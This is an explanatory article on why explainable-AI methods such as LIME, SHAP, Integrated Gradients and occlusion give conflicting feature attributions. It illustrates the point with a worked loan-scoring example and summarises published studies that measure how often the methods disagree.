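# The diversity problem in explainable AI: many explanation methods and no agreed way to judge them

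## What explanation methods are and what is asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to show people why a computer model produced the output it did. It has dozens of methods, and they often disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four common methods to a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counted it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor could not check either explanation against the model's true reasons, because no record of them exists. The diversity problem is that XAI has many methods that give conflicting explanations, and no agreed way to judge between them.

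In machine learning, a model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes facts about a new case, called features, and returns a number, called the score. A feature might be a person's age, a word in a letter or one pixel of a scan. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates a critical-care patient's risk of death from their age and existing illnesses. The actual outcome, death or survival, is the target, and the score only approximates it. People turn scores into decisions by adding a rule. For instance, a bank might refuse any applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is below 90%.

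A person can follow a short function by hand. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple arithmetic with millions of settings or more, which its developers did not choose one by one. The developers can see the inputs and outputs but have little idea what the steps in between mean.

Hospitals need explanations because a physician must check the clinical logic before a risky treatment, as Stefanowski (2026) notes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, and the law holds the physician responsible for what follows. An explanation may also expose an error or a bias in the data. For people affected by a decision, such as a bank's customers, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation should help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would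 have to change for a better result. The bank's engineers want to find faults in the model. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman notes that engineers may study dashboards of hypothetical cases, while a borrower may only need to know that a late payment lowered their credit score.

A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has to decide how much weight to give it. The law does not always require an explanation. Newman cites the 2017 case Loomis v. Wisconsin, in which an unexplained risk score with a potential racial bias did not violate due process. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Haufe and colleagues quote its requirement that the people who deploy such a system be able to "interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

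### The main families of explanation

Most of the methods in dispute are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is trained. Explanations can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its importance to the model's score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* Suppose a model has returned a high score for flu. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with some symptoms deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. They might show that sneezing and headache raised the score and the absence of fatigue lowered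 it. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g copies the real model f near the case, π sets what counts as near, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. The mathematics doesn't determine π or Ω, so somebody has to choose them. For images, feature attribution usually produces a heat map, also known as a saliency map, in which the brightest regions mattered most.

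A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, rather than how important each input was. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a person who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same person at £45,000. Counterfactual methods usually search for the smallest change that would alter the result. However, several different changes may alter it, and the smallest is not always the most useful, because it may involve something the person cannot change, such as their age. One can compute a counterfactual by running the model on altered applications, without looking inside it.

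Explanation by example shows other cases alongside the one being explained. These may be past patients whom the model treats almost identically, or prototypes, which are typical members of a class.

Data attribution also identifies past cases, but it selects them by their effect on training. It estimates how the score would have changed if a given record had been missing from the training data. An engineer might use it to find that a batch of mislabelled loans led to a refusal, even if none of those loans resembles the one refused.

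Concept-based methods explain a model's behaviour using concepts broader than a single pixel or word. For example, a researcher may find that a network recognises zebras through an internal component that responds to stripes, and report "stripes" as the reason. Many of these methods use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into components for people to label.

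Mechanistic interpretability looks further inside the model and traces which signals its components pass to one another. A language model's written account of its reasoning can also serve as an explanation, though it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

All these methods exist because the model is too large to read, but some models are simple enough to read directly. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted one to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its score is a sum of 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. Each term is a graph, so a doctor can look up how much a given age adds to the risk of death and redraw the curve if it is wrong. The model also predicted slightly better than a random forest, a much less readable kind of model, scoring 0.857 against 0.846 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing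 and 1 is perfect.

The claim that a model is readable also needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers once treated attention weights, numbers that some language models compute for each word, as a built-in explanation, and that later work cast doubt on this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that large language models have no known form that is readable by design.

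### Accuracy and credibility

An explanation has to meet two separate demands. The first is technical accuracy, which means that the explanation is true of the model or of whatever else it claims to describe. Researchers mostly use the term faithfulness for accuracy about the model's behaviour on a given input. The second is contextual credibility, which means that people who know the field have good reason to accept the explanation and use it for the task at hand. Credibility requires more than plausibility, the research term for how convincing an explanation looks.

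An accurate explanation of a model's output can conflict with what experts know. Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could stay at home. One of its systems learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Suppose a doctor wants to know why an asthmatic patient has a low risk score. "Asthma lowered it" is accurate, though no doctor should send the patient home because of it. An explanation that agrees with what doctors know about asthma, such as "Asthma raised it, but other features outweighed it", would be false. The project gave up its neural networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained, even though on one dataset they had scored 0.86 against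 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression on the same scale.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) corrects later accounts of the episode, which say that the machine missed the context. The developers had trained the model to estimate survival under usual hospital care and then applied it to survival at home, on the stated assumption that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. The asthma pattern was right for survival under hospital care. On this reading, changing the asthma term by hand, as Caruana and colleagues propose, fixes one result of the mismatch, but the model still estimates survival under hospital care instead of survival at home. An explanation's credibility therefore also depends on what the model is used for, and the same explanation would be acceptable in a study of how well intensive care works.

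Convincing but inaccurate explanations also occur in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained settings of image networks with random ones, which destroys what the networks had learned. The heat maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same. They looked sensible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model. The maps from plain gradients, a more basic method, did change. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge given a prediction of reoffending, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

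Popularity with users is weak evidence of accuracy. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people picked the best heat maps for photographs of animals and preferred a prototype method to two other methods. Their preferences don't show which method described the network correctly.

An accurate explanation can be valuable because it reveals a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, but both changes are what a buyer of such a system would want.

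Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, link these requirements in a chain: the prediction has to be accurate, the explanation has to be faithful and fit the user's needs, and the user has to understand it. They recommend checking faithfulness before the explanation's other qualities, partly because developers can do that without involving users.

### Why the right answer is usually missing

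Testing a prediction about a loan is simple in principle, because the borrower eventually repays or defaults. No similar outcome shows whether an explanation of the prediction is correct. Developers also cannot hire people to supply the ground truth, an independently known correct explanation to score others against, because people don't know how the model reached its prediction. If people understood the model, Jacovi and Goldberg write, "interpretation would be unnecessary". A radiologist can mark the tumour on a scan, but the mark shows where a radiologist would look, and the network may have relied on a watermark in the corner.

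A model's owner can print out every number in it, but those numbers don't provide a short account of its reasons in human terms. Any short account leaves things out, and which omissions are harmless depends on what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues find a deeper problem with LIME, whose inventors never defined which features a correct explanation would highlight. The procedure itself therefore became the definition of importance, and by that definition the method cannot be wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that any verdict on faithfulness depends on what people take the explanation to claim about the model.

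Someone who builds an artificial dataset or a very simple model can know the correct explanation in advance. Real situations, as Rawal and colleagues put it, come with no oracle, so researchers rely on indirect tests. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

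### More methods than definitions

Researchers propose new explanation methods faster than they develop ways to judge them. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025). Of these, 77% proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability, and 11% included a study with human users. More of the papers, 56%, reported some test of faithfulness, but without an agreed definition those tests may not measure the same thing.

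A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the counts by answering 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed, without judging whether the claims were sound. The team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors on that scale would not close the gap between 77% and 11%, but the 11% figures are rough. The count also covers more than post-hoc methods, which were the main subject of only about a quarter of the papers; about half dealt mainly with models interpretable by design. An earlier review that Rawal and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. Of roughly 300 papers proposing explanation methods, one in seven included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

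Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had, where predictions improved on shared benchmarks. They therefore reject the defense that machine learning has always advanced this way, with working methods first and theory later. Without such a signal, each new explanation method adds a candidate but no evidence that it improves on the old ones, and some of the practitioners they surveyed said they did not know which method to choose.

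## Why methods give different reasons for the same decision

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same model's refusal of the same applicant, even when both work exactly as their inventors intended. The loan example below shows how this happens in a credit model with only four inputs. It is adapted from an illustration in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

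### The loan example

An invented model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. It has four features, which lenders call factors, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). H is a short credit history. U is high credit utilization, meaning that the applicant already uses most of the credit available to them. D is a delinquency, or seriously late payment. Q is a run of recent inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit. The model's score is

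4HU + 3D + 2.5Q

The formula multiplies H by U, so they add 4 points when both are present and nothing otherwise. A delinquency always adds 3 points and recent inquiries always add 2.5.

The score is the log-odds of default, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance that the applicant defaults divided by the chance that they don't. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A working model would also add a negative constant to every score, since most borrowers repay. The example leaves the constant out for now because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

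The applicant has all four factors and scores 9.5. The lender has refused the loan and wants to state the two most important reasons. Most methods need a reference to explain the score. This is a comparison case whose values replace those of the features under test. Here the reference has none of the four factors and scores 0.

### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest methods switch one factor and record the change in the score. Let v(S) be the score when the factors in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. Then v(S) is 9.5 when S contains all four factors and 0 when S is empty.

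A method called occlusion removes each factor in turn from the full application. The importance of factor i is

a(i) = v(all four) − v(all except i)

With occlusion, removing the short credit history eliminates the term 4HU and lowers the score to 5.5, so H gets 4. Removing high utilization has the same effect, so U also gets 4. D gets 3 and Q gets 2.5. The lender would name short credit history and high utilization as its reasons. The four numbers add up to 13.5, although the two scores differ by only 9.5, because occlusion counts the joint effect of H and U twice, once for each.

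One can also start from the reference and add a single factor:

a(i) = v(i alone) − v(none)

A short credit history (H) adds nothing by itself, and neither does high utilization (U). Delinquency (D) adds 3 and recent inquiries (Q) add 2.5, so the lender would name those two as its reasons. The total is 5.5, which leaves out the joint effect entirely.

For each feature, the plain gradient measures the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The slope of 4HU with respect to H is 4U, which equals 4 for this applicant because U is 1. The full gradient is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the same values as occlusion. At the reference it would be 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, the same values as adding one factor.

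Gradients are popular because one backward pass through a neural network computes the slopes for every input. But a feature can change the prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the function is flat around the case in question, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

### Sharing out a joint effect

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For the loan, the calculation starts at the reference and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. A factor's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over every possible order.

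Four factors can be switched on in 24 orders. H adds 4 points if U is already on and nothing otherwise. U comes before H in 12 of the 24 orders, so the Shapley value of H is 2. The same reasoning gives 2 for U. D always adds 3 and Q always adds 2.5, so those are their Shapley values. The lender would name the two factors with the highest values, delinquency (D) and recent inquiries (Q).

The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i:

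φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, where d is the number of features and |S| is the size of S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For H, only the sets that contain U contribute, and their fractions add up to one half.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the total that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares for two games added together are the sums of the shares for each. But Shapley's proof assumes that v is already defined. In an explanation, somebody has to decide what v(S) means, including which reference to use and how to remove features.

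The values also take a lot of computation. The formula needs v for every set of features, which is 16 sets for the loan but more than a billion for a model with 30 features. Software for SHAP, the family of explanation methods based on Shapley values, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets, though a version for decision trees can compute them exactly and quickly.

Integrated Gradients reaches the same numbers for the loan by a different route. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the applicant, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

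IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 to 1. When all four factors have reached the value α, the slope for H is 4α. This slope averages 2 along the line, so H gets 2. U also gets 2, D gets 3, and Q gets 2.5. The total is 9.5, as with Shapley values.

The straight line is one choice of path. If the path instead raised H all the way to 1 before U started to move, H would get nothing, because U is 0 while H rises, and U would get all 4 points. The total would still be 9.5, since it depends only on where the path begins and ends.

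Integrated Gradients also depends on how the model behaves at values no applicant can have, such as half a delinquency. Replacing 4HU with 4H²U in the formula leaves every possible applicant's score unchanged, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. The Shapley values also stay the same, but Integrated Gradients now gives H about 2.67 and U about 1.33, and the plain gradient gives them 8 and 4.

### Fitting a formula to altered applications

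LIME, the method that fits a small linear formula to altered copies of a case, adds another setting. Suppose each copy of the application keeps each factor with probability p and otherwise takes the reference's value. The method then looks for the coefficients that minimize the average squared error of

b₀ + b₁H + b₂U + b₃D + b₄Q

The computer removes factors independently of each other, so the best coefficient for a factor is the average score of the copies that have it minus the average score of the copies that don't. The joint term averages 4p among copies with H, because a share p of them also has U, and is always 0 among copies without H. The coefficient for H is therefore 4p, as is the coefficient for U. The coefficients for D and Q are 3 and 2.5.

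The ranking depends on the setting p. H and U rank highest when p is above 0.75, and D and Q rank highest when it is below 0.625. In between, D leads and H ties with U for second. As p approaches 1, nearly every copy is missing at most one factor, and the coefficients approach the results of occlusion. As p approaches 0, the coefficients approach the results of adding one factor to the reference.

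LIME normally controls this through a weight that shrinks with distance from the original case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write a common version as exp(−δ²/σ²), where δ is the distance and σ is a width that the user sets. Suppose an average copy is missing half the factors and δ is the straight-line distance, so that δ² is the number of missing factors. The weighting then has the same effect as setting p to 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). For the loan, a width below about 0.95 puts H and U first, and a width above about 1.40 puts D and Q first. This calculation leaves out LIME's penalty on complicated formulas and assumes plenty of copies. Slack and colleagues describe LIME's choice of weights as heuristic.

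LIME's explanations can also vary because it uses too few altered copies. Slack and colleagues ran LIME on one person's record from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, first with 100 copies and then with 2,000, and got contradictory rankings of the features. They also tried their own version of LIME, which gives a range of uncertainty for each feature's importance. With 100 copies, the ranges overlapped too much to show which feature was most important, but with 2,000, one feature stood out. Using more copies fixes this sampling error, but it doesn't remove the differences caused by changing the width, because each width has its own correct answer.

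| Method | H | U | D | Q | Total | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor (occlusion) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | H, U |
| Plain gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 | H, U |
| LIME-style fit, p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.7 | H, U |
| LIME-style fit, p = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | D, Q |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | D, Q |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 | D, Q |
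| Add one factor to the reference | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | D, Q |

None of these rows contains a calculation error. Correcting a mistaken utilization record would lower an applicant's score by 4 points, but the reasons in four of the seven rows would not have led the applicant to that record. A later section covers which reasons a lender should state, which is partly a legal question.

### The choices behind the numbers

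Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods all remove sets of features, measure some behaviour of the model, and summarize the measurements. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they measure, and how they turn the results into an explanation. These choices can be made independently, and the team combined them in new ways to build more than 60 new methods.

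The loan results above differ mostly in the summary, which determines which features get credit for a joint effect. Covert and colleagues proved that LIME's regression, without its complexity penalty, can produce several of the other summaries if only the weights on the altered copies are changed. Putting weight only on the original and copies missing one feature gives occlusion, while putting it only on the reference and copies with one feature gives adding one at a time. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which averages over sets of features instead of orders.

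Shapley values need a specific set of weights. With four factors, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 1/4, copies that keep two get 1/8, and the formula has to match the model's output exactly for the applicant and the reference. KernelSHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, fits its formula this way. For these methods, choosing which altered cases matter most also determines how a joint effect is shared.

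Occlusion finds the 4 points in this example, but it can miss them in others. *Navigating Disagreement* also considers a penalty that applies if either of two factors is present. If H or U alone were enough to add the 4 points, removing one would change nothing, because the other would keep the penalty in place. Occlusion would give 0 to both, adding one factor would give 4 to both, and Shapley values would still give 2 to each. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values partly because they take account of every combination. However, a Shapley value of 2 doesn't match the effect of any single change to the application, which would be 4 or 0.

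Changing the reference can change the reasons. Suppose we compare the same applicant with someone who also has a short credit history but none of the other three factors. This person also scores 0, so the lender would have treated both references alike. The applicant and the reference now share H, so H gets 0, while U gets 4, D gets 3 and Q gets 2.5. The top two reasons become high utilization and delinquency. Occlusion, adding one factor, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give these numbers, because the joint effect now depends on U alone. The plain gradient still gives H a 4, since it doesn't use a reference.

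Explanation methods differ in how they remove a feature. A model needs a value for every input, so a method cannot just leave one out. Covert and colleagues list more than ten ways to remove a feature, including replacing it with zero, a default value such as grey pixels, or a random value from other records, blurring it, and retraining the model without it. Two of the most common are marginal removal, which draws the missing value from everyone's records, and conditional removal, which draws it only from the records of people who match the case on the remaining features.

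The choice between marginal and conditional removal can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of all applicants have both a short credit history (H) and high utilization (U) and the other half have neither, while delinquency (D) and inquiries (Q) each occur in half of applicants, independently of everything else. Under occlusion with marginal removal, H is replaced with 0 half the time, so the score falls by 2 on average. Removing U also lowers it by 2, while removing D lowers it by 1.5 and removing Q by 1.25. With conditional removal, every applicant who matches on U also has a short history, so removing H changes nothing. The same is true of removing U, so H and U both get 0, and D and Q rank highest.

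Researchers disagree about which rule is better. Marginal removal tests the model on applicants who don't exist, here ones with high utilization and a long credit history, so no training data shaped its scores for them. Conditional removal relies on statistical association, so a feature's importance depends on what it reveals about other features as well as on what the model does with it. Sarpong and Commey cite experts on each side. Covert and colleagues proved that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with both the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. That is a good reason to use it if v(S) should be the best prediction from partial information, but a lender who wants to know which inputs moved the score may want a different rule.

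A method's name often doesn't identify the rule it uses to remove features. "SHAP" covers both rules. KernelSHAP removes features marginally by default, and the version for decision trees offers two options that differ whenever features are correlated. Someone reviewing a SHAP explanation therefore needs to know which rule produced it.

The reasons also depend on which model behaviour is measured. The loan example explains log-odds, but the lender could ask for an explanation of the probability of default. In that case, the model's constant affects the Shapley values. If it is −7, the reference has a 0.1% chance of default and the applicant has a 92% chance. Shapley values for the probability are about 0.26 for H, 0.26 for U, 0.22 for D and 0.18 for Q. Short history and high utilization are now the top two reasons, whereas Shapley values for the log-odds put them last. The model, applicant,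 reference, removal rule and summary are all the same. The ranking changes because a probability responds most to extra points near the middle of its range, and the 4 points that short history and high utilization add jointly usually move the applicant through that middle range.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a different account, which also covers gradient methods. They start from LIME's idea of a simple model g that imitates the real model f near one case. A method draws altered versions of the case x₀ from a neighbourhood Z, then picks from a class G of simple models the one with the lowest average error:

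g* = the g in G that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) for ξ drawn from Z

The symbol ξ stands for the random alteration, and the loss ℓ measures the error. A valid loss is zero only if g matches f throughout the neighbourhood, although methods that compare gradients can miss a constant difference between the two. Han and colleagues proved that eight popular methods fit this description. All eight use a linear g and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

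| Method | How it alters the case | What the linear formula must match |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | switches off one feature | the fall in the score |
| LIME | switches off random sets of features, with more weight on close copies | the score |
| KernelSHAP | switches off random sets of features, with Shapley weights | the score |
| C-LIME | adds random noise to the features | the score |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise to the features | the gradient |
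| Plain gradient | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | the gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies all features by one random fraction between 0 and 1 | the gradient |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies all features by a fraction close to 1 | the gradient |

This lets us read each explanation of the loan as a formula for other applicants' scores. Occlusion's numbers give 4H + 4U + 3D + 2.5Q − 4, with the constant chosen to match the refused applicant's score. This formula is exact for anyone with H, U or both, and 4 points too low for anyone with neither. The numbers from adding one factor give 3D + 2.5Q, which is exact except for people with both H and U, such as the refused applicant, whose scores it puts 4 points too low. Shapley values give 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q, which is exact for people with both H and U or neither, and 2 points too high for people with just one.

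The "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this pattern. It states that however closely an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, some other neighbourhood contains a point where its error is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all possible inputs.

In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original case to the input where the explanation has its largest error, so it includes that input. The error at that input is at least d(f, G), because even the best model in G has an error that large somewhere.

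For the loan, d(f, G) is 1 if G contains all linear formulas. A linear formula can't represent the 4-point joint effect of H and U, so the sizes of its errors on the four combinations of H and U must add up to at least 4 points, and at least one error must be 1 point or more. The formula 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q − 1 achieves this minimum, but it is off by exactly 1 point for every possible applicant.

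The theorem needs only a valid loss and a class of simple models, and it holds for any kind of model or data. It proves only that a bad neighbourhood exists. The straight line in the proof may lead to a case that no lender will ever see, so the result doesn't show that an explanation is poor for realistic applicants. It also doesn't show that all methods are equally good, because the best explanation follows once someone has specified the neighbourhood, the loss and the class of simple models. If the real model is in G, d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem doesn't establish that a bad neighbourhood exists.

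Han and colleagues base their practical advice on the case where the real model is linear, which they argue a good method should recover. For example, a linear model might add 0.03 points for each percentage point of credit utilization, and an applicant might be at 80%. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 0.03, the model's own weight. Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return 0.03 × 80, or 2.4, if the reference is zero. By this standard, these five methods fail to recover the model, although a small change to the loss fixes Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.

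For features measured on a continuous scale, they therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the repaired methods. This advice reflects a preference for rates over contributions, which a lender need not share. An engineer checking the formula might want the rate (0.03), whereas an applicant asking what counted against them might reasonably want the contribution (2.4).

Han and colleagues rule out gradient methods for features that are only present or absent, because such features have no values in between. The change from HU to H²U shows why. For the loan, this leaves occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, which still disagree about the top two reasons. The remaining advice from Han and colleagues is to choose the neighbourhood that suits the context, which the lender already had to do at the start.

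None of the eight methods suits features that take several separate values, such as a number of dependants. Switching such a feature on and off tests only two of its values, and a model could behave differently at the others. Some well-known methods don't fit the account. DeepLIFT, for instance, can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

The team also tested how much the neighbourhood matters, using a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 cases, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and checked how little the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group did best on the kind of alteration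 its own methods use, so the choice of alteration can bias this way of scoring explanations.

### What later theory adds

Sarpong and Commey bring these accounts together in a taxonomy based on 105 earlier works. They trace differences between methods to five choices: the meaning of a missing feature, the reference, the distribution of altered cases, the path (as in Integrated Gradients), and the conservation rule, which some methods use to pass the score backwards through a network layer by layer without losing any of it. They call the result of different choices "disagreement without error". Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution rests on assumptions, which they want researchers to report alongside the numbers.

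That phrase fits the loan example, but it could also be used to excuse real errors. Slack and colleagues' runs with few copies contradicted each other, and that disagreement did involve error. A heat map that stays the same when researchers randomize the network's settings is also faulty, regardless of the assumptions reported with it.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a person learns about a model from an explanation of one case. It tests whether the explanation narrows the range of models that are possible given what the person already knows. It finds that common post-hoc explanations are uninformative if the person makes no assumptions about the model or only weak ones, but become informative if the person can assume that the model is simple or robust. It also conjectures informally that useful local explanations exist for every case only if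 the model is already simple.

In the loan example, a lender who receives the Shapley values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 cannot tell whether the model is 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q or 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q, because both produce the same values for this applicant. Correcting the utilization record would lower the score by 4 points under the first formula and by 2 under the second. If the lender already knows that the model only adds its factors, the four values describe it completely. Otherwise, the lender would have to run the model again with the utilization record changed to see the effect.

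## How often explanations disagree and how practitioners choose

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna et al. (2024) measured how often explanations disagree on real data and asked data scientists what they do when it happens. The paper, first released in 2022, gave the disagreement problem its name.

The team first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 (88%) almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 (84%) often found that the explanations disagreed. Some interviewees meant that two explanations listed different top features, or the same features in a different order. Others meant that a feature supported the prediction in one explanation and opposed it in another. Some looked only at the relative importance of features they cared about, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

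### Measuring disagreement

Krishna et al. turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, which compares the k most important features in each explanation:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

The user chooses k, and a feature's importance is the size of its number, ignoring its sign. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both explanations give it the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign.

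The other two measures cover all the features, or any set the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation, also known as Spearman's coefficient, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the ranks of feature i in the two explanations, and ā and b̄ are the average ranks.

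For the refused loan, occlusion ranks short credit history (H) and high utilization (U) joint first, delinquency (D) third and recent inquiries (Q) fourth. Shapley values rank D first, Q second, and H and U joint last. Tied features share the average of their positions, so H and U each have rank 1.5 under occlusion and 3.5 under Shapley values. The average rank in both lists is 2.5. The products of each feature's two deviations from that average sum to −3.5, and the squared deviations sum to 4.5 in each list, so the rank correlation is −3.5/4.5, or about −0.78.

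| Occlusion compared with Shapley values | Top two factors | All four factors |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | – | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | – | −0.78 |

Feature agreement rises from 0 to 1 only because any two lists of all four factors must contain the same factors. A feature agreement score therefore means little without k and the total number of features.

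The measures also compare only the order and sign of the numbers, not their size. Shapley values and adding one factor to the reference both rank D first, Q second, and H and U joint last, so their rank correlation is 1. Yet Shapley values give H and U a combined 4 points, while adding one factor gives them none.

### Results on real data

The team compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used two datasets of personal records, COMPAS with 7 features and German Credit with 20, plus one of news sentences and one of photographs. The six types of model ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For methods that rely on random samples, the team used enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from the sampling error that Slack and colleagues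 found in LIME.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one of the 1,198 defendants in the test data, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Because this threshold is so low, the finding shows that this kind of disagreement occurs with almost every pair of methods, but not that it is typical.

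On COMPAS, feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures. However, Krishna et al. compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists share at least three. Two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or about 0.71, just below the 0.75 that they treat as the limit of serious disagreement.

The plain gradient consistently agreed well with SmoothGrad, as did Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed much more. This fits the account by Han and colleagues, in which the first two methods measure how fast a model's output changes with each input feature, while the other two measure how much each feature contributes to the output. Some of the measured disagreement therefore occurs because the methods correctly measure different quantities.

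Disagreement was greater on the news sentences. The team compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Rank agreement is a harsh measure because moving one word from last place to first shifts every other word by one position and reduces the score to 0. Feature agreement ignores order, and it reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and Gradient × Input. Random lists would score about 0.25, so these two methods did choose many of the same words.

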